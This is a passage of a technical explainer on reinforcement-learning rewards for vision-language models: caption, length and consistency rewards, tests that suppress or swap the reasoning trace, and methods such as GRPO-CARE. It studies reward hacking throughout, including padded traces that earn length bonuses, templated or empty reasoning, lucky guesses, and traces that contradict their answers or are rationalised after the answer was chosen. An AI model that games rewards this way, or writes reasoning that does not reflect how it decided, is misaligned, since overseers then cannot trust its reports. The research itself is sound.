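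The proposed remedy makes the model describe the image before it reasons. The format reward now requires a detailed caption between "info" tags, followed by a reasoning trace and an answer. To keep the caption from becoming another empty sentence, the program gives it to the language part of the model, without the image, and asks the original question. If the answer is right, the response earns a caption reward with a weight of 0.1. Accuracy and format are worth one point each.

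The researchers tested the two changes on smaller training sets. They trained on ChartQA, which contains questions about charts, for the two mathematics benchmarks and on A-OKVQA, which contains questions about everyday scenes, for the other two.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| Plain GRPO | 59.0% | 18.2% | 54.2% | 82.6% |
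| With caption format | 62.6% | 20.9% | 60.4% | 85.5% |
| With caption format and reward | 64.6% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 87.6% |

The caption format accounts for more than half of the gain over plain GRPO on every benchmark. But the full method also depends on the KL penalty, which *Visionary-R1* gradually reduces during training. With the penalty's weight fixed at 0.04, the model ended up producing long, meaningless text and scored 60.9 percent on MathVista, less than before training. With the weight fixed at 0.008, the model put a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged, left the think tags empty, and scored 60.7 percent. Gradually reducing the penalty in plain GRPO added only 0.6 points, so that change alone doesn't explain the improvement.

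These results are good evidence that describing the image helped a 3-billion-parameter model. They don't show that short traces caused the poor transfer, because the comparison didn't include a reinforcement learning run in which the model answers directly.

A guess can earn the caption reward too. If the vision-language model invents the caption "a bicycle leans against the wall to the right of the door", the language model will answer "a bicycle" and the program will mark the caption as informative. Even when the caption contains nothing useful, the language model will be right about a quarter of the time on questions with four options. The researchers added an instruction to filter answers and reasoning out of the caption, which addresses copied answers but not invented details.

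### When a short trace is enough

For questions as simple as the shopfront one, a long trace may only add opportunities for error. *To Think or Not To Think* (2025) found that during training on image classification, response length dropped sharply at certain steps while the accuracy reward rose significantly. It concluded that explicit thinking matters less for classification and proposed training with a prompt that asks for the answer directly.

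Zhao and colleagues tested whether models still need their traces after training. In the Stop-Think condition, they replaced the trace with the fixed text "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer" and had the model answer immediately. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five models tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench | Spatial-MM, objects | Spatial-MM, multi-hop | WhatsUp |
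|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.1 | +6.2 | −0.1 |
| Video-R1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Vision-R1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker | −1.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +5.2 | +2.3 |

Removing the trace improved accuracy in 12 of the 25 comparisons, reduced it in 12 and left it unchanged in one. The largest gains came on multi-hop questions, which combine several spatial relations and should have benefited most from reasoning. Zhao and colleagues name Video-R1 and Vision-R1 as the models that changed most, but their figures show larger changes for SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial.

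The trace made the models more certain. The entropy of the answer tokens, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, rose under Stop-Think in every measured case. For Video-R1 on CV-Bench, it rose from 0.15 to 4.13, while accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Confidence after a long trace is therefore poor evidence that the trace helped. All five benchmarks test spatial perception, so the result may not carry over to geometry proofs or long calculations.

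A long trace can also harm perception. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three reasoning models at different points in their traces and made them answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

They then had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's mistakes. Misreading the image accounted for 55 percent, faulty logic for 33 percent and wrong knowledge for 12 percent. Interrupting the model earlier would have given the right answer in many of the misread cases. The paper puts these at 32.35 percent, which appears to be a share of all mistakes. That would be 59 percent of the misreadings, consistent with the paper's statement that most of them were recoverable. But a mistake counts as recoverable if the model is right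 at any interruption. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of ten interruptions would be right at least once 94 percent of the time, so a mistake can count as recoverable because of a lucky guess, even if the model never read the image correctly.

Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to "visual forgetting". In an example from Vision-R1, the share of attention going to the image fell to almost nothing as the reasoning trace grew. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because attention adds up to one and each new word takes a share. They also showed models the image again at intervals, which raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points, averaged over models and benchmarks. This is stronger evidence for visual forgetting than the drop in attention.

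*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) instead removed the image partway through the reasoning. By the middle of its reasoning, the 72-billion-parameter model QVQ-72B-Preview depended on the image much less. This may be harmless if the model has already written down everything it needs, but if its first description is wrong or incomplete, it continues from that text without going back to the image.

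### Suppressing and swapping the trace

Stop-Think can be used to test whether any model needs its reasoning trace. The developer runs the same questions with normal traces and with a fixed neutral one, keeping the image, options and parser the same. If replacing the trace changes whether the answer is correct on 100 of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise.

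Swapping the trace tests whether the answer follows what the trace contains. For the shopfront, the developer could insert "To the right of the door, a ladder leans against the wall" and see whether the model answers A. Zhao and colleagues ran a version called Wrong-Think, in which they began the trace with a statement supporting a random wrong option and let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, and for VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the probability of the correct letter dropped close to zero.

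VLAA-Thinker shows why both tests are useful. Suppressing its trace changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any benchmark, but giving it a wrong trace badly misled it. A model's answers can therefore depend heavily on its trace even when writing the trace barely changes its accuracy.

| Neutral trace | Wrong trace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unchanged | Answer unchanged | The answer doesn't depend on the trace |
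| Accuracy unchanged | Answer follows it | The trace can steer the answer but adds no accuracy |
| Accuracy falls | Answer follows it | The trace contributes to right answers |
| Accuracy falls | Answer unchanged | The model may need room to work, or the neutral text may have confused it |

To check for confusion, the developer can try several neutral texts and compare how often the parser finds an answer.

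Neither test shows whether the model is using the image or guessing. Emptying the trace will not change the answer, whether the model sees the bicycle in the photograph or picks it because bicycles are common outside shops. The developer should therefore repeat the suppressed run without images. If accuracy drops from 66 percent to near chance, the answers depended on the pictures and the short trace is probably adequate. If accuracy hardly changes, the model is using something other than the pictures, and a longer trace would only make the guess harder to detect.

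Suppressing a templated trace removes little, so the first test can't show whether real reasoning would have helped. To check that, the developer can insert an accurate description of the image, written by a stronger model that has not seen the question. If the model then does clearly better, it would mean that it is failing to extract information it could use. A second training run with answer-only prompts, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, is a more direct test and uses much shorter rollouts.

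### Paying for every token

After seeing the generic traces, Zhou and colleagues added 0.001 to the reward for each token the instruct model wrote. Average length grew substantially, but CV-Bench accuracy stayed roughly flat. In one response, to a question about where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model wrote that the giraffe was in the foreground. It then wrote that the giraffe was not above the person, that the person was not above the giraffe, and so on until it hit the token limit.

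This response would have earned a low reward. If the 700-token limit from the main run also applied here, text that reached the limit without giving an answer would earn 0.7, while a short correct answer in the right layout would earn just over 2. But when two responses have the same layout and are both right or both wrong, the longer one always earns more. Training that keeps pushing a model towards longer text will sometimes make it reach the limit before it finishes.

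Normalisation cancels the small coefficient on the length reward, as it does with the format reward. If all eight rollouts are correct and well formed, and four have 40 tokens while the other four have 60, the longer ones get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones get −1, whether each token adds 0.001 or 0.0001 to the reward.

The bonus also applies to wrong answers. When all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and well formed, the model can learn only to write more.

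### A padded guess above a short sound answer

*Video-R1* uses a more careful length bonus, given only to correct responses of 320 to 512 tokens. A long wrong response can't earn it, and the model gains no extra bonus by writing more than 512 tokens. The bonus is the same at any length within the range, and a correct response can still earn it with padding instead of reasoning.

The sound trace in the shopfront example, with its basket and brick wall, is about 40 tokens long. Here is the start of a response that could earn more:

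> *Between the think tags:* I need to consider every option with care. A surfboard belongs at the beach, so I can set it aside. Shops often have bicycles outside. To be thorough, I will consider every option once more. A surfboard still belongs at the beach...

Suppose it continues like this for 350 tokens and ends with B. Accuracy and format are worth one point each and the length bonus is worth 0.2, so the sound response earns 2 and the padded guess earns 2.2. The next table gives the advantages in two groups of eight rollouts. The first group has two short, sound responses, two padded guesses that happen to be right, and four wrong answers. The second has six short, sound responses and two padded guesses.

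| Group | Short and sound | Padded lucky guess | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, no length bonus | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Four right, with bonus | +0.81 | +1.17 | −0.99 |
| All right, no length bonus | 0 | 0 | none in group |
| All right, with bonus | −0.58 | +1.73 | none in group |

In the first group, the bonus only changes how strongly training reinforces each kind of right answer. In the second, training discourages the six sound responses and strongly encourages the padded guesses, and the size of the bonus doesn't affect this result. Groups like the second become more common as the model improves, so a bonus that had little effect early in training can later determine which responses training reinforces.

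Normalising the bonus separately and then giving it a weight of 0.2 would shrink the two advantages to −0.12 and +0.35 but would not change their order. A developer who wants a length range should first measure how long sound reasoning traces are for each type of question. A minimum of 320 tokens might suit a problem with several calculations, but a trace for the shopfront question would need about 280 tokens of padding to reach it.

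### Limits and penalties on long traces

Under a limit on response length, the model loses the accuracy point if it runs out of room before answering but isn't penalized for a short response, so the limit doesn't reward padding. Vision-R1's developers kept traces short early in training and then allowed longer ones. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to reduce overthinking. The early limit has to leave enough room for the hardest questions, or the model will learn to skip reasoning that it needs.

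A gradual penalty gives some warning before the limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, add this term to the reward for a response of |y| tokens:

$$\min\left(0,\;0.3\times\frac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}})-|y|}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\right)$$

For their vision-language model, the limit is 4,096 tokens and the buffer is 512. There is therefore no penalty up to 3,584 tokens, and the penalty is 0.15 at 3,840 tokens and 0.3 at the limit. Accuracy is worth 1 and format 0.5, so a right answer at the limit still earns 1.2, compared with 0.5 for a short wrong one. Normalisation can enlarge this penalty too. If all eight rollouts are right and only one enters the buffer, that rollout's advantage is −2.65, however small its penalty.

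Hong and colleagues penalise only wrong answers. In their GRPO runs, wrong responses were longer than right ones, and the gap widened during training. (The introduction gives the opposite order, but the curves and the design of the penalty both agree with this one.) If a wrong response of length L is longer than the average right response, their method multiplies its negative advantage by

$$\alpha=2-\mu^{\,\bar L-L}$$

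Here L̄ is the average length of the right responses and μ is slightly greater than 1. If μ were 1.01, the penalty would multiply a wrong answer's advantage by 1.63 if the answer were 100 tokens longer than L̄, and by 1.95 if it were 300 tokens longer. Because the penalty is applied after normalisation, the multiplier can never exceed 2. When all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are still zero, so the penalty can't favour shorter responses there.

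Their 3-billion-parameter model improved from 57.8 to 66.2 percent on MathVista and from 54.1 to 61.3 percent on MMStar. These gains also reflect a change in the KL penalty, which the method relaxes for right answers to hard questions. The threshold has a weakness on multiple-choice data because short lucky guesses count as right responses. They lower the average length, so more of the long, genuine attempts exceed it.

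### When the loss changes the length

Length can rise or fall even when the reward contains no length term. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so each token's share of the update is the advantage divided by the response's length. If two right responses both have an advantage of +1, every token in a 40-token response gets 0.025 and every token in a 400-token response gets 0.0025. The closing think tag is one of those tokens, so training pushes the model ten times harder to stop reasoning where the short response did than where the long one did. Wrong responses have negative advantages, so training discourages each token less in a long response than in a short one.

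Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that these effects roughly balance in GRPO but not in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). GSPO uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token, and clips whole responses. When the clipping range lets the ratio rise more than it can fall, as is common, clipping removes more wrong responses than right ones. Right responses then dominate the update, which pushes the model toward shorter responses. Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss in GSPO by its length, so that every token counts equally.

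They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each of the three losses on ViRL39K, a set of visual reasoning questions. They repeated two of the runs after adding DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of harder text-only mathematics problems, which they paired with blank images. The last column shows the average over six visual mathematics and logic benchmarks.

| Loss | Training data | Response length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
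| None (untrained) | none | not applicable | 39.2% |
| GRPO | ViRL39K | grew | 44.0% |
| GSPO | ViRL39K | collapsed | 43.6% |
| LUSPO | ViRL39K | stayed long | 45.6% |
| GSPO | ViRL39K and DAPO-MATH-17K | grew | 43.6% |
| LUSPO | ViRL39K and DAPO-MATH-17K | longer than with GSPO | 45.9% |

With the same data and reward, responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, but the two methods finished within half a point of each other. Adding the harder problems prevented the collapse in GSPO's response length and left its average score unchanged. On these benchmarks, then, the collapse by itself did little to lower accuracy, and falling length would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

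LUSPO's lead over GRPO comes mostly from LogicVista, a benchmark of visual logic puzzles, where it scored 7.2 points higher. On the other five benchmarks, the lead averages 0.4 points, and LUSPO scored lower on two of them. The gains on text were larger. A 30-billion-parameter text model scored 76.3 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition with LUSPO and 59.2 percent with GSPO. The extra length probably helps more with long derivations than with most questions about pictures.

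Counting every token equally also gives long responses more total influence. If their advantages are equal, a padded 400-token guess would contribute ten times as much to the update as a sound 40-token answer. LUSPO removes a bias towards brevity but does not distinguish padded guesses from sound answers, and combining it with a length bonus on easy multiple-choice questions would be risky.

### Reading the training curves

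Average length alone doesn't show most of these differences. A developer should plot the lengths of correct and incorrect rollouts separately, alongside the accuracy and format rewards, and record how many rollouts reach the token limit.

| Pattern in the curves | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Length drops early while accuracy rises, and stays low | Direct perception, guessing or a template | Suppress the trace, with and without images |
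| Length drops while the format reward rises, then recovers | The model is learning the layout, as in Tan and colleagues' runs, or dropping unwanted text such as HTML | Read responses from before and after the drop |
| Length rises while accuracy stays flat | A length bonus is paying for padding | Count repeated phrases and look at groups where every answer is right |
| Many right responses cluster just above a minimum length | The model is padding to reach the bonus range | Cut the traces short and see whether the answers change |
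| Wrong responses grow longer and right ones don't | The loss discourages long wrong answers too weakly | Compare with a loss that counts tokens equally |
| Length keeps falling with no length term in the reward | The loss favours short right answers, or the questions are easy | Change the loss and the data in separate short runs |
| Length shoots up while the format reward crashes | The model has collapsed into meaningless text | Return to an earlier checkpoint and review the KL penalty |
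| One tagged part grows while the think tags empty | The model has moved its reasoning to another part | Log the length of each part separately |

The first pattern needs the most care, because the curves can look the same whether the model has improved at perception or learned to guess. If the no-image test rules out guessing and suppressing the trace doesn't reduce accuracy, the developer can leave the traces short. If the test shows that the model is guessing, the developer needs to fix the questions before addressing the length.

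## Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer

A model can write a reasoning trace and then give an answer that contradicts it. For the shopfront question, the trace might describe a ladder to the right of the door while the answer is B, the bicycle. If B is correct, the response still receives the full accuracy reward. Several methods therefore add a reward for agreement between the trace and the answer. This makes the two agree more often, but an answer that agrees with its trace can still be a guess.

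### Measuring agreement with a judge

Agreement is usually measured by giving a language model the question, the trace and the answer, and asking it whether the answer follows from the trace. This judge generally isn't shown the image, so it checks only the text. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge for the five tuned models described earlier, and had GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B judge the same responses. All three gave the same verdict on 89 to 94 percent of responses, depending on the benchmark.

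Three judges can make the same mistakes, so the researchers also recruited eight people to label 600 responses, with three people per response. Qwen3-32B matched the majority label 91.8 percent of the time. It flagged as inconsistent 41 of the 425 responses that people considered consistent, and passed 8 of the 175 that they considered inconsistent. A reward that used this judge would deny credit to about one in ten consistent responses.

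*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports two recurring causes of such errors. Some questions have their options printed inside the image, so a text-only judge can't tell that "the bicycle" in the trace and "B" in the answer mean the same thing. In other cases, the model revises an early conclusion so briefly that the judge misses the change.

Papers also disagree about how to score traces with no conclusion. Zhao and colleagues told their judge to answer "yes" if the think tags are empty. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts any trace without a conclusion as inconsistent. Under this stricter rule, Qwen2-VL-2B trained with ordinary GRPO was inconsistent in 100 percent of its responses to PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Consistency rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

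### Disagreement grows when only the answer counts

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL with an answer-only reward and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 51 to 54 percent over training. The share of responses whose reasoning and answer disagreed rose from 6 percent at step 60 to 19 percent at step 140.

Right answers that the reasoning didn't support grew from 2 to 6 percent of all responses. Jia and colleagues subtract these from accuracy and call the result reliability-conditioned accuracy. It peaked at about 51.2 percent between steps 20 and 30 and ended at 47.4 percent, so by this measure the model got worse for most of the training run. Still, right answers made up only about a third of the inconsistent responses at the end of training.

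Inconsistency between the reasoning and the answer rose from 5.9 to 20.4 percent on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 14.7 percent on open ones, so rewriting the questions in open form would not have prevented the increase. On multiple-choice questions, the model typically settled on one option in its reasoning and then gave another option's letter. On open questions, it often derived one result and then gave a different number.

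The size of the effect varies between runs. In another comparison in the same paper, a run on ViRL ended with 8.2 percent inconsistency, while a run on text-only arithmetic problems lowered inconsistency from 5.0 to 3.4 percent. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise on seven spatial benchmarks. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 65.1 percent and inconsistency from 7.4 to 26.1 percent.

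One explanation is that the model often reads the answer directly from the image. The reasoning trace then has no effect on the reward, and nothing in training keeps it consistent with the answer. Cao and colleagues found evidence for this in several Qwen models. When the trace's conclusion and the final answer disagreed, the final answer was right more often. But Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Video-R1-7B, where right reasoning with a wrong answer was much more common than the reverse.

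### GRPO-CARE, step by step

Chen and colleagues' method, GRPO-CARE, uses a slowly changing copy of the model, called the reference model, to measure how strongly a trace supports the answer, so it needs no judge during training.

1. The model writes a group of rollouts, and the program gives each its accuracy and format rewards.
2. The program keeps the rollouts whose accuracy is at least the group average, which with rewards of 0 and 1 means the right ones. A trace that argues consistently for a wrong answer can't earn a bonus.
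3. The reference model reads the video or image, the question and the trace. The program records the average probability that it gives to the tokens of the answer.
4. The program caps this probability at 0.95, so pushing it higher earns nothing.
5. It averages the capped probabilities, subtracts 0.01, and gives a bonus of 0.5 to every kept rollout at or above the result.
6. It adds the bonus to the other rewards and computes the GRPO advantages. The objective has no KL penalty.
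7. Every ten steps, the reference model moves slightly towards the model in training, keeping 99.5 percent of its old weights.

Suppose four of eight shopfront rollouts are correct, and the reference model gives their answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60. After capping, the average is 0.85, so the threshold is 0.84 and the first three get the bonus. If all eight rollouts have the right format, the first three each have an advantage of +1.15, the fourth has +0.44, and the four wrong ones each have −0.98.

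Normalisation can make this bonus too sensitive. If all eight rollouts are right, and seven reach the cap while the eighth has a probability of 0.93, the threshold is 0.9375. The eighth rollout misses the bonus and gets an advantage of −2.65 because its probability is two percentage points lower than the others.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of their kitchen-video questions and tested it on the three levels of SEED-Bench-R1. The first level uses videos from the same source as the training data, the second uses unfamiliar kitchens, and the third adds other settings and tasks, such as hobbies and work. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reasoning trace sufficiently supported its answer.

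| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to the probability | 56.6% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Reference model answers again from the trace | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GRPO-CARE raised the consistency rate by 24.5 points and accuracy on the hardest level by 6.7 points. Removing the KL penalty accounted for 12.1 and 4.6 of those points, respectively. Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty constrains reasoning traces more than answers because traces have many more tokens. A developer could try a run without the penalty before building anything else, although *Visionary-R1*'s runs with a weak penalty show that this can also go wrong.

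The bonus itself added 1.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy on each level. These are single runs, so chance may account for part of each difference. When the reference model wrote a new answer from the trace, much as ACRE does after shuffling the options, consistency was highest but accuracy was lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling a new answer.

### Ranking the right answers against each other

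Jia and colleagues also reward only right answers, but they compare the traces with one another. A text-only judge, gpt-oss-20b, reads the question, the stored answer and all the right rollouts together. It sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning and may declare ties. With K right rollouts, one that ranks above b others and ties with c others gets the score

$$s=\frac{b+\tfrac{1}{2}c}{K-1}$$

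The program subtracts the average score, which is always 0.5, from each correct rollout's score and adds the result to its accuracy point. Suppose four of eight shopfront rollouts are right. The judge ranks the trace with the brick wall first, two guesses tied in the middle and a templated trace last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The wrong rollouts earn 0. The advantages are +1.79, +0.89, +0.89 and 0 for the right rollouts and −0.89 for each wrong one. Because the templated response has an advantage of 0, training no longer encourages it, even though its answer is right.

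The table compares this reward with three alternatives. One uses Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, a process reward model, to score each step of the trace. Another uses gpt-oss-20b to score each response individually, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Right but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With step scores | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
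| With separate judging | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With group ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Ranking improved the last measure by 7.3 points over answer-only training, while separate judging improved it by 4.9. The exact formula for turning ranks into rewards mattered little. The default scored 54.7 percent, and three alternatives scored between 53.2 and 54.7 percent.

Step scores kept inconsistency low, but accuracy ended where it had started. Jia and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the trained model's traces drifting away from the text used to train the process reward model. The reward's design may also have contributed. In their formula, the step scorer receives the question and the trace but not the final answer, so it can't detect an answer that contradicts the trace. The program also adds the average step score to the reward even when the answer is wrong, so a wrong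 answer after steps that look flawless could earn as much as a right answer after steps that all scored zero.

Jia and colleagues compared the judges' stability by scoring the same responses to 500 questions four times. The average variance of the reward was 0.026 with separate judging and 0.016 with ranking. Some of this difference may arise because ranking always gives a wrong response a reward of zero, which doesn't vary between scorings.

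### Combining agreement with accuracy

Like a format reward, a consistency reward can outweigh the accuracy reward after normalisation, especially late in training, when many groups contain only right answers. Kancheti and colleagues compared several ways to combine the consistency and accuracy rewards. Some of their runs also rewarded traces for visual grounding, which means describing the image accurately or marking the right regions.

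| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and region rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy multiplied by consistency, format by region reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency as a constraint | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Consistency and grounding as constraints | 67.2% | 1.7% |

To enforce the constraints, the program normalises each reward separately and adjusts its weight during training. The weight on consistency rises if fewer than 95 percent of the right answers in a batch have consistent traces, and falls otherwise. The program ignores wrong answers when checking this target, because the model could otherwise meet it by arguing coherently for wrong options. Keeping the weights fixed gave 66.3 percent accuracy and 1.1 percent inconsistency, so most of the improvement in consistency came from separate normalisation.

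Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a small text classifier instead of a judge. Adding the classifier's score to the other rewards cut inconsistency to about 1 percent or less on three of five benchmarks, but average accuracy was 52.9 percent, compared with 53.2 percent for ordinary GRPO. When the rewards were normalised separately, accuracy averaged 54.6 percent.

More than half of that last gain comes from one benchmark, MathVision, and may have little to do with consistency. On MathVision, the reported inconsistency rate for ordinary GRPO is 15.8 percent of valid responses, but 59 percent of all responses fall in the inconsistent and wrong category. The most likely reason for the difference is that many responses had no readable answer, perhaps because they hit the 512-token limit. The consistency reward may have helped mainly by getting the model to finish more responses.

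Cao and colleagues also gradually reduced the weight of the consistency reward in some runs. Their formulas normalise each reward separately after weighting it, which cancels the weight, so the reduction has no effect until the weight reaches the cut-off and the program drops the reward.

*Video-R2* (2025) normally uses consistency between the reasoning and the answer as a condition for another reward. When it instead rewarded consistency directly, regardless of the other rewards, overall accuracy clearly fell.

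### Training with misleading captions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a consistency reward also makes a model harder to mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 49,000 questions about spatial relations, counting and geometry. When they rewarded only the answer, accuracy rose, but the share of responses that were both right and consistent generally lagged behind it. In another run, Qwen3 checked every response, and a right answer was rewarded only if the reasoning agreed with it. This kept that share close to accuracy.

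They also added hints to the training questions. Each spatial or counting question had a 40 percent chance of coming with a hint, which was equally likely to be a correct caption, a wrong caption, a correct start to the reasoning trace or a wrong one. With the answer-only reward, training with these hints made the model much more resistant to wrong captions. It often began with its own description of the image, which led it away from the caption's claim. The hints helped less against wrong starts to the trace, and they didn't stop the decline in consistency.

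Combining the hints with the consistency reward made training unstable, and the model's responses often collapsed. In one test question, a false caption placed celery sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The model trained only with hints described the scene and answered "carrot sticks", while the model trained with both copied the caption into its reasoning trace and answered "celery sticks".

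Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct hints caused this. Copying a correct caption produces a correct answer and a trace that agrees with it, so the model earns full reward without looking at the image. Copying a wrong caption earns nothing, but copying may still be the easiest strategy to learn for a model that can't tell correct captions from wrong ones. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than they varied with the choice of training data, so the collapse may not occur in every such run.

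### What agreement can't show

The trace "The answer is B" agrees perfectly with the answer B, and so does a trace arguing that people often leave bicycles outside shops. The table shows how each method would be expected to treat five traces that precede a right answer to the shopfront question, based on how the method works.

| Trace | Judge of agreement | GRPO-CARE's reference model | Ranking judge |
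|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the bicycle and the brick wall | Consistent | High probability | Near the top |
| Describes the bicycle with invented details | Consistent | Probably high | Near the top |
| Argues that bicycles are common outside shops | Consistent | High probability | Below traces with visual evidence |
| "The answer is B" | Consistent | High probability | Near the bottom |
| Describes a ladder | Inconsistent | Lower | Near the bottom |

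Only the ranking judge can be expected to score a trace that describes the bicycle above a guess, but it isn't given the photograph, so it can't detect invented details. GRPO-CARE's reference model is given the photograph, so an empty trace can pass, as it can under ACRE.

Kancheti and colleagues' results show that reasoning can agree with the answer but describe the image inaccurately. With all their constraints, 98.3 percent of responses were consistent, but a judge with access to the images accepted only 86.0 percent of the visual claims in the reasoning traces. On MindCube, a spatial reasoning benchmark, the judge accepted 60.1 percent.

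Agreement also doesn't show that the trace caused the answer. A model might recognise the bicycle at once, settle on B and then write a trace to match. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the trace and the answer, and distinguish it from the stronger claim that the trace reflects how the model reached its decision. Testing the stronger claim requires seeing whether the answer changes when the trace is altered, as in the swapping test described earlier, or removed, as in Stop-Think.

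A consistency reward can even encourage the model to adjust its reasoning trace to fit an answer it has already chosen, because this earns the same reward as basing the answer on the trace. If the model's direct impression of the image is more accurate than its reasoning, as Cao and colleagues' comparison suggests for some models, adjusting the trace is the easier way to keep the rewards for both consistency and a correct answer.

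In other cases, the reward could make the trace influence the answer too much. Zhao and colleagues started SpaceR's reasoning with a false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture. The model continued the false argument but correctly answered "bottom right". A consistency reward would withhold credit from that response. In their own training runs, models with the consistency reward tended to rely too heavily on misleading text. After such a run, a developer should check how often the model answers correctly despite a false trace, as well as how often its answers agree with its own traces.

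*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a trace is useful. It cuts the trace after each step, has the model finish the response four times from that point, and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. Using these scores in place of the accuracy reward raised average accuracy on four video benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.7 percent. But the scores don't measure improvement over starting with no trace. An empty step would get the highest score on a question that the model always answers correctly, and so would "The answer is B" on the shopfront question.

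### Computing cost

The next table compares the extra work for one question with eight rollouts.

| Method | Extra work during training |
|---|---|
| GRPO-CARE | The reference model reads each right rollout |
| Small classifier | The classifier reads each rollout |
| Group ranking | One judge call, if at least two rollouts are right |
| Separate judging | Eight judge calls |
| Consistency and grounding constraints | One judge call per right rollout, plus one for each sentence that describes the image |
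| Continuations from each step | Up to 192 partial responses |

GRPO-CARE should need about as much compute as ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty, which already runs a reference model over every rollout. The small classifier takes little compute to run, but Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 label about 719,000 responses and trained the classifier on part of them. The classifier was right on 87 percent of test cases overall and 81 percent of mathematics cases, where it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent responses.

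Group ranking needs fewer judge calls, but its single prompt must hold every correct trace, so it saves less when traces are long. Wu and colleagues reduced computation by sampling four responses per question instead of eight and training on only 1,250 questions. Each question could still require 96 continuations, and they name efficiency as the method's main limitation.

Measuring agreement takes much less compute than rewarding it. A developer can have a judge check a few hundred responses at each checkpoint and read some of those it flags. If inconsistency stays low, the run doesn't need any of these rewards. If it rises, the developer can remove the KL penalty in a short trial run, which adds no compute, and see how much of the inconsistency remains.
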